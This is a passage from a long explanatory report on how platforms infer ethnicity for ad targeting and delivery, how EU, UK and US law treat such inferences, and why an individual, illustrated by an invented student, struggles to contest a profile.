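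EU law lets people ask a company for a copy of their data, which the large platforms provide as a downloadable file. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) compared the files from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The Instagram and TikTok files listed inferred interests, but the YouTube file did not. The Instagram file also named advertisers that had used data about the person, and showed whether they had used a customer list, earlier contact with the person or a visit to a shop. None of the three files gave the targeting criteria for the adverts the person had seen.

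To test whether the records were complete, the researchers ran automated accounts that watched 20 to 25 short videos at a time, in about 30 sessions per platform, and compared their logs with the downloads. TikTok's file contained everything and YouTube's contained 99.5%. Instagram's left out the videos watched in its Reels feed but included the likes on those videos.

The files also covered different periods. YouTube provided a person's whole viewing history, TikTok usually about six months and Instagram two weeks at most. Someone trying to work out why Instagram had linked them to an ethnic community would therefore have no more than two weeks of viewing to examine, even if the inference used years of it.

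### Adverts that other people saw

An advert library is a public, searchable collection of adverts. It is the only one of the four tools that can show people adverts they did not receive, which is what they are least able to notice for themselves.

Meta opened its advert library in 2019 with a focus on politics and social issues. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) reports that the library's information on those adverts includes their text, their dates and the make-up of the audience that saw them. A separate dataset records whom the advertiser wanted to reach. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the library has also included targeting and delivery information for adverts shown in the EU since August 2023. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep such libraries.

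In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its advertising library was not transparent enough and did not work reliably (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In the same month TikTok made a binding promise to publish advertisers' targeting criteria in its own library, along with a breakdown of the audience by gender, age group and country (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*).

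That breakdown would let a woman in Lyon find out that a job advert had gone mostly to men. It does not include ethnicity, so a French woman of Algerian descent could not find out whether the advert had gone mostly to people of other ethnic backgrounds. Either woman would first have to think of looking for the advert.

### What disappears with a label

Facebook made one kind of discrimination harder when it removed its ethnic labels, but it also removed a source of evidence. The labels had let the Minnesota writer see how Facebook had classified her, let Pew ask people whether their classification fitted, and let journalists show that advertisers could use the labels to exclude people.

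In an invented example, an expensive private college in 2019 aims its adverts at people labelled as having an African American affinity. A Black woman who wonders why she keeps seeing them can open her ad preferences, find the label and remove it. In 2026, the college lets Meta's software choose the audience, and she gets the same adverts because the software predicts from her likes and clicks that she will respond. Her list of interests now includes gospel music and hair care but nothing about ethnicity. The notice gives the college's intended audience as adults in the United States, which is accurate. She has no label to remove and no reason to suspect that ethnicity is involved.

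The evidence suggests that racial skew in advert delivery has continued since the labels were removed. Imana and colleagues published their findings on skew in college adverts in 2024, well after the removal. They did not compare delivery before and after, so the removal may have reduced the skew somewhat.

Official audits can also miss indirect targeting of sensitive groups. EU law forbids platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses special category data, and outside auditors must check that the largest platforms comply. Solarova and colleagues read the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. On YouTube, the auditors confirmed that advertisers could choose only from an approved list of options that excluded sensitive categories. On TikTok, they tested whether the system blocked adverts containing forbidden keywords. For Facebook and Instagram, they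 noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used. Solarova and colleagues point out that checking whether sensitive options or words are blocked cannot show whether permitted options, or patterns in people's behaviour, single out the same groups.

Platforms still have a reason to keep ethnicity off a settings page, since anyone who picks up an unlocked phone could read a label there and learn something the owner had kept private. But hiding an inference protects people from this exposure only if the platform also stops acting on it, and users can't check whether it has.

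### Would fuller explanations do more harm than good?

Platforms have reasons for keeping notices short. *Targeted Advertising on Social Media* (Speicher, Grigic-Hlaca and colleagues, 2017) mentions the objections that complete explanations would overload users and reveal business secrets. A third objection is that people could use the details to game the system.

Few people would read through 247 attributes. Karnam and colleagues surveyed 400 people in Germany, France, Italy and Spain and found that the law's demands conflict, because participants took "concise" to mean only the relevant information and "transparent" to mean all of it. But a short notice doesn't have to give the least informative reason. If 90% of users meet one criterion and 1% meet another, the rarer one explains far more about why a particular person saw the advert. Karnam and colleagues also built a browser tool that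 lets people choose how much detail they see, which avoids much of the conflict.

Facebook had another argument for saying less. According to Quartz, research had found that users thought very detailed explanations were creepy. They would rather read that they were loyal to a brand than see a list of their purchases. The same users also wanted specific, understandable explanations, so the finding supports careful wording more than vagueness.

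Trade secrecy is a good reason not to publish the model that predicts clicks, which competitors could copy, but a much weaker reason to hide an advertiser's criteria. Facebook showed its menu of options to anyone who opened its advertising tool, so it would have revealed little by telling users which ones an advertiser had picked. Publishing how many people in each group saw an advert would not reveal the model either, although for ethnicity the platform would first need to know or estimate each person's group.

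Worries that people will game a system once it is explained make most sense for fraud and spam detection, where a cheat gains by knowing the rules. Users seem to gain little from manipulating their own advertising profiles beyond seeing different adverts. Advertisers, however, can easily game short notices. Facebook's notices gave the most common criterion, so an advertiser could hide a sensitive one by adding a very popular one. Facebook replied that its review process aims to catch malicious advertisers before their adverts run, but that process had approved ProPublica's discriminatory housing adverts within minutes.

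## What does the law say about an ethnicity that was guessed?

In the EU and the UK, a company that guesses people's ethnicity for advertising generally needs their explicit consent, even if the guess is wrong. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a company there can usually make the guess. Federal law matters mainly when someone uses the guess to deny people a home, a job or a loan. Some states add other rules.

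### Data "revealing" ethnic origin

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force in the EU since 2018, a company can often use most personal data without asking if it has a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests don't outweigh. But Article 9 prohibits processing data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", along with data on matters such as religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include medical care, certain public interests, and data that people have clearly made public themselves. The exception that fits advertising is explicit consent. The UK kept the same rule when it left the EU.

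A ticked box marked "Black" clearly reveals ethnic origin. It is less clear whether a guess from someone's browsing does, because the browsing records don't mention ethnicity and the guess may be wrong. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with both points, but in cases about other traits.

A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The case *OT* (C-184/20) arose when the head of an environmental organisation refused to file a declaration. In August 2022 the Court held that publishing a partner's name amounted to processing special category data, because readers could work out the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

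The Court relied partly on the verb "reveal", which it said also fits information that emerges "following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing". The Austrian privacy group noyb quotes this passage in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025). Article 9 uses "revealing" for ethnic origin but "concerning" for health and sexual orientation, and the Court accepted that "concerning" might suggest a more direct link. It read both words broadly to avoid protecting some sensitive traits less than others. If anything, the argument for covering indirect clues is stronger for ethnicity than for the trait in the case.

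*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, arose after Germany's competition authority barred Facebook from combining users' accounts with records of what they did on other websites and apps without their consent. The Court held that a company processes special category data if it collects data on visits to sites about sensitive subjects, such as gay dating sites or the sites of political parties, links that data to an account and can thereby reveal a sensitive trait. The prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition covers all of it.

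The Court also held that people do not make their interests public merely by visiting a site. Clicking Like makes them public only if they have chosen settings that show the Like to an unlimited number of people.

Facebook's defence of its ethnic labels, that an affinity is not an ethnicity, would therefore be weak under Article 9. The prohibition still applies when the label is wrong, as it was for the Minnesota writer, or when its purpose is not to identify ethnicity. Facebook applied the labels to users in the United States, so the question never reached a European court.

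### How strong must the clue be?

The Court has not set a threshold for how probable an inference must be. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), about a pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon, it held that customers' orders were health data even though a buyer might be ordering for someone else, so some degree of probability was enough.

In the earlier invented example, ten Facebook Likes made it 92% likely that a user was African American, and a single Like raised the chance only slightly. A court that followed *Lindenapotheke* would probably say the ten Likes reveal ethnic origin. If it said the same about one Like, nearly all browsing would be special category data, since most popular sites attract some ethnic groups a little more than others. Companies would then need explicit consent for almost everything, and people would probably click "agree" without reading, as they do with cookies.

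In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, treats an inference as special category data if the company can draw it with reasonable certainty. An educated guess also counts if the company makes it in order to treat people differently. For example, a shop doesn't need a special justification to keep a customer list that includes surnames typical of an ethnic group, but it does need one to pick out the customers with those surnames and send them marketing. This approach is workable, but it gives weight to the company's purpose, which the EU Court said does not matter. British courts may take account of EU rulings made since the end of 2020 but do not have to follow them.

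Ad delivery is the hardest case, because Meta's software can predict clicks without producing an ethnic label. The Court treats a company's purpose as irrelevant, which suggests that Article 9 could still apply. But the Meta case concerned sites on sensitive subjects, and the Court has not decided whether many individually harmless clicks can together reveal ethnic origin.

### Was the Grindr fine about a guess?

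On 2 October 2026 Norway's data protection authority fined Xandr, an advertising company that Microsoft bought in 2022, NOK 92 million (about €8.5 million). Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. The case concerned auctions for advertising space in Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the authority found that Xandr had processed at least people's advertising IDs and internet addresses, together with the fact that they were using Grindr. It held that these were data concerning sexual orientation.

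The fine concerns indirect revelation, as in *OT*, rather than profiling, because the authority did not find that Xandr had worked out anyone's orientation or put anyone in a "gay" segment. Grindr argued in its own case that women and straight people could download the app too, but noyb reports that the Norwegian courts rejected this argument.

By the same reasoning, an auction message showing that someone uses a dating app for Black singles would probably reveal their ethnic origin, even if no bidder inferred it. The decision also matters for companies further down the advertising chain. Xandr argued that it was following Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for obtaining consent (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). The authority found Grindr's consent invalid and said that each company had to check for itself that consent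 was valid.

noyb's *Privacy win* (2026) calls the decision a valuable precedent for similar cases. That is fair as far as the reasoning goes, but regulators in other countries don't have to follow it, and Xandr had three weeks to appeal, according to Chen (2026), in *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*. It also took nearly seven years. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained in January 2020 about data collected under a consent system that Grindr replaced that April. Rijo adds that Xandr deleted records of its processing while it knew it was under investigation.

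The Austrian postal service's case is closer to ethnic profiling because it involved guesses. The service used location and other information to estimate which party a person might vote for, then sold addresses to the parties. noyb puts the eventual penalty at €16 million.

### A ban on adverts that consent does not lift

The Digital Services Act is stricter than the GDPR on advertising. Article 26(3) bans online platforms from showing people adverts based on profiling that uses special category data. Unlike Article 9 of the GDPR, it has no exception for consent. The ban has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others, except small businesses, since February 2024. Because it uses Article 9's list of sensitive traits, the Court's broad reading of that list should apply here too.

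The ban covers online platforms, meaning services that publish what their users post, such as Facebook or TikTok. A newspaper's website that sells its advertising space by auction is not an online platform, so the ban largely does not apply to businesses like Xandr. The UK has no equivalent ban.

The clearest result so far is a change LinkedIn made without being fined. In February 2024 civil society groups complained to the European Commission that LinkedIn let advertisers target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, which can indicate ethnicity or politics. The Commission asked LinkedIn for information, and in June LinkedIn withdrew the option in the EU, saying it wanted to prevent a misconception. The Commission therefore never had to decide whether membership of, say, a network for Black engineers is special category data. In July 2025 campaigners made a similar complaint about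 advertisers on X, but the Commission's fine on X that December concerned other duties.

LinkedIn's group option was easy to find because it was on a menu, but when a delivery system learns to favour one ethnic group, there is no menu option to find or withdraw.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. Its texts differ sharply on inferred data.

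| Text | What counts as special category data | New exception for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Commission draft, leaked in November 2025 | Only data that "directly reveals" the trait of a specific person | Yes |
| Official proposal, 19 November 2025 | No change | Yes, for sensitive data that remain in AI systems or their training data despite efforts to avoid them |
| Council position, 21 October 2026 | No change reported | Yes, for sensitive data that are there only incidentally |

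The leaked draft would have removed most guesses about ethnicity from Article 9. In *OT*, the Court had included data that reveals a sensitive trait only through deduction or cross-referencing, but the draft's explanatory text reused the Court's wording to exclude it. A dating site member who ticked "Black" would have kept the protection, while one who left the box empty and whose ethnicity the site guessed would have lost it. noyb pointed out that people who hide a trait are often those who most need protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, argued that information about sensitive traits mostly comes from correlations.

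The draft tried to address a real problem: companies struggle to separate sensitive from ordinary data when almost any data can hint at a sensitive trait. But it did so by dropping protection even when companies set out to guess someone's ethnicity. The Commission left the change out of its official proposal. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

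The official proposal kept a separate exception for AI. A company developing or operating an AI system could process special category data that ended up in the system, provided it took steps to avoid collecting such data and removed any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The Council of the EU represents the member states, and its presidency proposed limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the position the Council adopted on 21 October takes the same approach and does not allow companies to collect such data on purpose.

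The exception would not permit deliberate guessing. Under the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, it does not apply if a company needs the sensitive data for its purpose. A data broker that trained a model to sort people by ethnicity would still need consent.

The exception could matter more for systems that weren't built to infer ethnicity. Software that predicts clicks is probably an AI system under the EU's broad definition, and the exception covers operating a system as well as training it. Suppose a regulator told a social network that its users' likes revealed their ethnicity. The network could reply that it didn't need that information and couldn't remove it without rebuilding the model. It would then have to stop the data from being "used to infer outputs", but the February draft doesn't explain what that means for a model that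 has learned patterns linked to ethnicity without storing a label.

The advertising ban in the Digital Services Act would still apply, because it refers to the list of sensitive traits in Article 9, not its exceptions. By narrowing that list, the leaked draft would probably have narrowed the ban too.

The Council's other changes are less specific to ethnicity. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. It also wants the law to state that AI companies can rely on legitimate interest for ordinary personal data. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls this a "digital expropriation" and argues that the listed safeguards add nothing to existing duties. noyb's phrase "virtually no restrictions" seems too strong because, as Cornelißen notes, companies would still have to weigh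 their interest against people's own. It is uncertain how much this would limit them in practice.

None of this is law yet. The Council, the Parliament and the Commission can begin negotiating once the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. In early October the camps in the Parliament were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

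### Between privacy law and equality law

Data protection law governs how companies handle information, and equality law governs how they treat people. Wachter (2019), in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising*, argues that grouping people by their assumed interests can fall outside both. A platform can claim that it holds no sensitive data because it has recorded an interest in Black culture, not anyone's race. It can also argue that equality law covers discrimination based on race but not on interests. EU equality law also applies only in certain areas, such as employment, welfare, and goods and services.

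The rulings in *OT* and the Meta case have closed much of the data protection gap since she wrote. For the equality gap, she proposes relying on the concept of discrimination by association, which means treating someone worse because of their connection with a protected group, whether or not they belong to it.

The Court of Justice applied this idea to ethnicity in *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015). An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had put the meters in a mostly Roma district on poles six or seven metres up, too high to read. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained that she couldn't check her bills. The Court held that the EU's race equality directive could protect her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

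If an employer excluded people with an inferred interest in African American culture from seeing a job advert, a White user who followed Black commentators would miss it along with many Black users. Under Wachter's approach, any of them could complain, and the Black users wouldn't have to prove or disclose their ethnicity. The platform could no longer defend itself by distinguishing affinity from ethnicity.

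The comparison with Dupnitsa has limits. Everyone there knew that the district was mostly Roma, whereas an advertising audience may match an ethnic group only loosely. Zang found that Facebook's African American label covered Black and White voters at almost the same rate, so a court could reasonably doubt that excluding people with that label was a disadvantage linked to race. It is also unclear whether failing to show someone an advert denies them access to a job or service. Nikolova could see the poles, but Wachter accepts that companies' secrecy would make cases about advertising hard to prove, and that some groups created by algorithms match no protected trait.

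Since January 2024, Britain's Equality Act has allowed people who lack a protected characteristic to claim indirect discrimination if a practice puts them at substantially the same disadvantage as people who have it.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and her Oxford colleague Brent Mittelstadt proposed a different remedy in 2019. They argued that data protection law gives people more control over the data a company collects than over the conclusions it draws from that data, although the conclusions often do more harm. Their "right to reasonable inferences" would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions.

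Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. A lender that estimated ethnicity from browsing and used it to set interest rates would fail the relevance requirement, even if the estimate was accurate. An insurer that used a hobby as a sign of risk would have to show that the hobby predicted claims.

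Critics can object that companies would have to reveal valuable methods, which EU law also protects as trade secrets. But the explanation could probably describe the type of data and the error rate without publishing the model. Deciding who would judge what is "acceptable" is harder, since people disagree about whether, for example, a postcode is a fair basis for an insurance price. Critics can also object that companies, like people, should be free to form opinions. That argument is weaker when the opinion determines who sees a job advert than when the company keeps it to itself.

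For ethnicity, a test of statistical reliability could also encourage companies to collect more data to make their guesses more accurate, and an accurate guess exposes people more. Article 9 already goes further by prohibiting the guess unless an exception applies. The right would add most where a company infers something that correlates with ethnicity but that no court would call special category data. People would still need to know about an inference to challenge it, but the company would have to justify it in advance even if nobody complained.

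### Federal law in the United States

American federal law mostly regulates decisions rather than guesses. The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in lending, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in employment. A landlord who uses a data broker's ethnic segment to exclude Black families from an advert for a flat breaks the law by excluding them, not by buying the segment. None of the three laws covers adverts for phone plans or films. An 1866 law bars intentional racial discrimination in contracts of all kinds, but claimants must show that the outcome would have been different if not for their race.

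If an employer rejects a woman because it wrongly thinks she is Black, she has lost the job because of race, in the ordinary sense. Yet some federal trial courts have dismissed employment claims of this kind because the claimant did not belong to the group the employer assumed. *CHEZ* supports allowing such claims.

Skewed ad delivery is harder to challenge because often nobody intended it. The main legal tool is disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination, and the federal government has been abandoning it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing disparate impact rules a low priority. The agency that handles job discrimination complaints decided to close its pending disparate impact cases by the end of September. In November the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its credit rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate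 impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The statutes have not changed. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Private groups can still sue, but they can't demand a company's records before filing a case, as a regulator can, and those records hold most of the evidence about ad delivery. The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing adverts came from an earlier period of enforcement.

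### State laws on inferred ethnicity

About twenty US states have general privacy laws, and most require consent before a company processes data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin. The GDPR uses the same word, but American courts have not interpreted it as the Court of Justice has.

Colorado's rules define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate traits such as racial or ethnic origin. A company needs consent for these inferences too, unless it meets conditions that include deleting them within 24 hours and not sharing them. Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, prohibits selling sensitive data even with consent.

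California counts the inferences a company uses to build a profile of someone as personal information, and lets people see them on request. People can also limit the use of sensitive information, including data that reveal ethnic origin, unless the company isn't processing the data in order to infer things about them. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice held that the company's aim doesn't matter. A company whose software was built only to predict clicks but learns ethnic patterns could therefore escape California's limit and still face Article 9 in Europe. In most states only the attorney general can enforce the privacy law, so people who suspect a violation can't sue.

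### Google and adverts chosen by age

A pending case about age may show how far a platform is liable for the targeting tools it offers. Two web users over 60 argue that Google violated a California anti-discrimination law by letting businesses target adverts by age. Major advertising industry groups backed Google in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Ad Industry Backs Google In Fight Over Age-Based Targeting* (2026).

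Platforms in such cases usually rely on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for content other people provide. They argue that the advertiser wrote the advert and chose the audience. In 2023 a California appeals court rejected this defence in the case of a woman who said Facebook had kept insurance adverts from her because of her age and sex. The court reasoned that Facebook had designed the targeting tools and helped decide who saw the adverts.

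If the users win against Google, their argument should also apply to tools that select people by ethnicity, since the state's main civil rights law for businesses explicitly covers race. But that law generally requires intentional discrimination. Google's menu has an age setting, so an advertiser who uses it has plainly chosen people by age. Intent would be harder to show against an advertiser who selected an interest in gospel music, and harder still if the platform's software chose the audience. A lawsuit against Meta in Washington, D.C., over the delivery of college adverts raises that last question for race.

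## Why is it hard for one person to contest a profile?

To contest a profile, a person has to suspect that it exists, find out which company holds it, get a copy of the inference, and show that it is wrong or unlawful. She then has to prove that it changed how the company treated her, show that other people got something better, and win a remedy worth the effort. Companies hold most of the evidence for these steps, and failing at any one of them usually ends the complaint.

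Maya is an invented 19-year-old Black student who lives in Washington, D.C. Most of the college adverts in her Facebook and Instagram feeds promote for-profit colleges, whose students tend to end up worse off than comparable students elsewhere. European law gives people more rights against profiling than American law does, so we can also ask what she could do if she lived in Dublin.

### Suspecting it and finding the company

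Nothing in Maya's feed looks odd, because a student would expect to see college adverts. Her legal rights don't help much at this point. The GDPR requires companies to tell people what data they collect and why, even if nobody asks, but they usually do this in a privacy policy that is the same for every user. Her best chance of noticing a problem is to come across someone else's research, such as the 2024 audit that found for-profit college adverts reaching a larger share of Black users than public college adverts. That would give her reason to be suspicious of how Meta treats Black users in general, but no evidence about her own feed.

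Some of the data Meta uses may come from companies a person wouldn't think to ask. The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025), which opened a lawsuit against Meta over college adverts, describes Meta's tracking code registering clicks about a student's ethnicity on the website of the ACT, a US college entrance exam. Maya could have told an exam company that she was Black without realising that Meta might record it.

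In Dublin, she could ask each company where it got her data and who received it. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must normally name the recipients if the person asks, and can't just describe them as "advertisers". Each company has a month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex, so tracing a record through three companies could take nine months. Meanwhile, Instagram's downloadable record of what someone has watched goes back two weeks at most.

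Advertising companies that know Maya only by a cookie number may say they can't find her. Under the GDPR, a company that can't tell which records belong to a person doesn't have to act on most requests unless the person provides identifying information. She would have to find the cookie in her browser and send its number to a company she had never heard of.

### Getting hold of the inference

The right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, including inferences, and to know why the company uses the data and where it came from. The Article 29 Working Party advised companies to let people see their profile and the segments they are in.

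Maya wouldn't have to explain why she wanted the data. In 2023 the Court sided with a patient who asked for his dental records because he was thinking of suing the dentist. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for a Digital Omnibus would let companies refuse requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. Those purposes might include gathering evidence of discrimination.

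Contesting a profile is harder still if Meta has no inference to send Maya, which is possible because its software can choose adverts without producing an ethnic label. She would then need to know how the software used her likes, friends and browsing. EU law gives people a right to that explanation, but mainly for fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

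### Two rulings about credit

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can make them only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. If the decision uses data revealing ethnicity, the company generally needs explicit consent. For all decisions restricted by Article 22, the company must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

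In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court considered who makes such a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score predicting whether someone will repay a loan. After a bank turned down an applicant, SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

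*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check, although her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, hadn't properly explained the logic of the check. The court enforcing that ruling then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to do in practice.

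In February 2025 the Court ruled that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not. If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it cannot simply refuse, but must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she can see.

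### Does choosing an advert count as a decision?

Meta's software picks Maya's adverts without human involvement, so the choice is automated. It is much less clear whether the choice affects her as significantly as being refused a loan would. In its 2017 guidelines, the Working Party said that targeted advertising often doesn't have such a significant effect, and gave the example of a fashion shop advertising to women of a certain age around Brussels. But it said that some adverts could, depending on how intrusive the profiling is and whether it exploits a weakness. Its example was someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans and gets further into debt.

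Maya's case falls somewhere between the two. An advert for an expensive college doesn't stop her from applying to a cheaper one. But if she sees such adverts nearly every day in the year she is choosing a college, and few for public colleges, they could influence one of the most expensive decisions of her life. The Working Party also counted decisions that affect access to education, such as university admissions, as significant, though an advert is not an admissions decision. The Court has not ruled on the point.

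If choosing adverts doesn't count as an automated decision, Maya can still ask for her data but probably can't demand an explanation of the logic or a human review. *SCHUFA* would help her more if someone used a profile to make a firmer decision about her. Suppose a college bought scores from a data broker and offered scholarships only to people above a cutoff. If the college relied heavily on the scores, the broker would have made an automated decision and would have to explain it.

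Even a full explanation might not tell Maya whether her ethnicity mattered. Dun & Bradstreet could tell its customer what would have happened if she had been older or had lived elsewhere, but Meta has no ethnicity field that it could change to make the same comparison.

### Correcting a guess

Under Article 16, people can have inaccurate data about them corrected, and the Working Party applies this to inferences as well as to data that people supplied. This helps people whose ethnicity a company has inferred wrongly, but it doesn't help Maya if a company infers that she is Black, because she is. Discrimination often depends on the company getting someone's ethnicity right.

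The right to have inaccurate data corrected is also of little help against probabilities. The Working Party gives the example of a doctor's computer that puts a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. If he never develops it, the entry wasn't necessarily inaccurate, because it only described a risk. He can still have a statement added to his record. Similarly, if a company records a 75% chance that a white woman is Black, based on her surname and address, it can say that the figure is right for people with that surname and address.

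Correcting even a plainly wrong label may mean disclosing the truth. To have Facebook change her label from African-American, the Minnesota writer would have had to tell it that she was white. Facebook would then have had a reliable record of her ethnicity instead of a bad guess.

A company could also ask for proof. In March 2025 the Court ruled on a similar dispute about gender, in which Hungary's asylum authority had registered a trans man as female. It held that the authority could ask for reasonable evidence before correcting the entry but could not insist on surgery. Reasonable evidence of ethnicity is hard to define, since most EU governments issue no document that records it.

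Someone with a wrong label can avoid this by asking the company to erase the label instead. If the company never had explicit consent to process data revealing ethnicity, it has to erase the label whether it is right or wrong. If the label has cost them a job or a service, they may be able to claim discrimination by association without stating their own ethnicity.

### Objecting

The right to object, in Article 21, is the simplest to use. People can object, without giving a reason, to a company using their data for direct marketing, including related profiling, and the company must then stop. It can continue other uses that rest on its legitimate interests if it has compelling grounds. Where a company relies on consent, people can withdraw it instead.

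But if Maya objected, Meta would only have to stop using her profile for marketing from then on. She would not find out whether her ethnicity had affected the adverts she had already seen, and she would still have missed the public college adverts before her application deadlines. Her objection would not change the adverts shown to other Black students.

She could instead complain that Meta had unlawfully processed data revealing her ethnicity. She would have to persuade a regulator that her likes and browsing revealed it, even though Meta had no ethnic label for her.

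### Proving that ethnicity made the difference

Even if Maya gets all the data she asks for, she still has to show that she saw the adverts for for-profit colleges because she is Black, and not because she searched for online degrees or lives near a campus.

The audit doesn't prove that any one person saw an advert because of the skew. In one pair of adverts that the Equal Rights Center cites, 54.0% of the people who saw the for-profit college's advert were Black, compared with 46.6% for the public college's. If each advert had reached 1,000 people, that would be 540 and 466 Black viewers. If the for-profit advert would have reached the same mix of people as the public one without the skew, then 74 of its 540 Black viewers, or about 14%, saw it because of the skew, and the rest would have seen it anyway.

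American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, and a 14% chance is well below that standard. The same numbers are still good evidence that Meta's system treated the two groups differently. Washington's Human Rights Act would make Maya's claim a little easier to prove, because it forbids denying someone equal service "wholly or partially" for a discriminatory reason. She wouldn't have to prove that race was the only reason, but she would have to show that it played some part in her own case.

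EU equality law helps here by shifting the burden of proof. If a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that there was none. Those facts can include statistics about a group.

### Showing that others got something better

Maya also has to show that white students saw more adverts for public colleges, but her right of access covers only her own data. Meta could rightly refuse to give her its records about other students, because those records are the other students' personal data.

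The Court of Justice dealt with the same problem in *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012). Galina Meister, an engineer of Russian origin, applied twice for a job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked whether the company had hired someone else and why. The Court held that EU law gave her no right to this information, but that a national court could take into account the company's refusal to share it.

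Meister at least knew that the company had rejected her application. Maya doesn't know which public colleges ran adverts that could have reached her. She could ask white classmates to show her their feeds, but comparing a few dozen feeds would not reliably reveal a gap of seven percentage points.

### Is the remedy worth the effort?

Someone who gets this far may win little. The leading EU ruling on compensation, from May 2023, also concerned an inference. Austria's postal service had calculated that a man was likely to favour a certain political party. He found this insulting and asked for €1,000. The Court held that a breach of the GDPR alone does not entitle someone to compensation, so he had to show he had suffered harm, although it could be minor. Maya would likewise have to show that not seeing an advert had harmed her.

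The Dun & Bradstreet case, which began with a phone contract at €10 a month, shows how long such disputes can last. According to *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the Vienna court sent its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union in February 2022 and got its answer three years later.

A person can claim more in Washington, D.C., where the consumer protection law allows $1,500 for each violation, or three times her losses if that is more. But Meta's terms, which Maya accepted when she opened her account, require users to bring any dispute in a federal court in northern California or a state court in San Mateo County, as Meta's *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) sets out. She would need a lawyer willing to take on Meta there for a claim worth a few thousand dollars. If she lived in Dublin, she could sue in Ireland or complain to the regulator for free.

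An individual can sometimes get further. One Facebook user, Samantha Liapes, brought the case that led to a 2023 California appeals court ruling on insurance adverts. But she complained mainly about age and gender, which advertisers could choose from a menu. Techdirt's *An Appeals Court Broke Media Advertising* (2023) called the ruling "really terrible".

### An organisation sues instead

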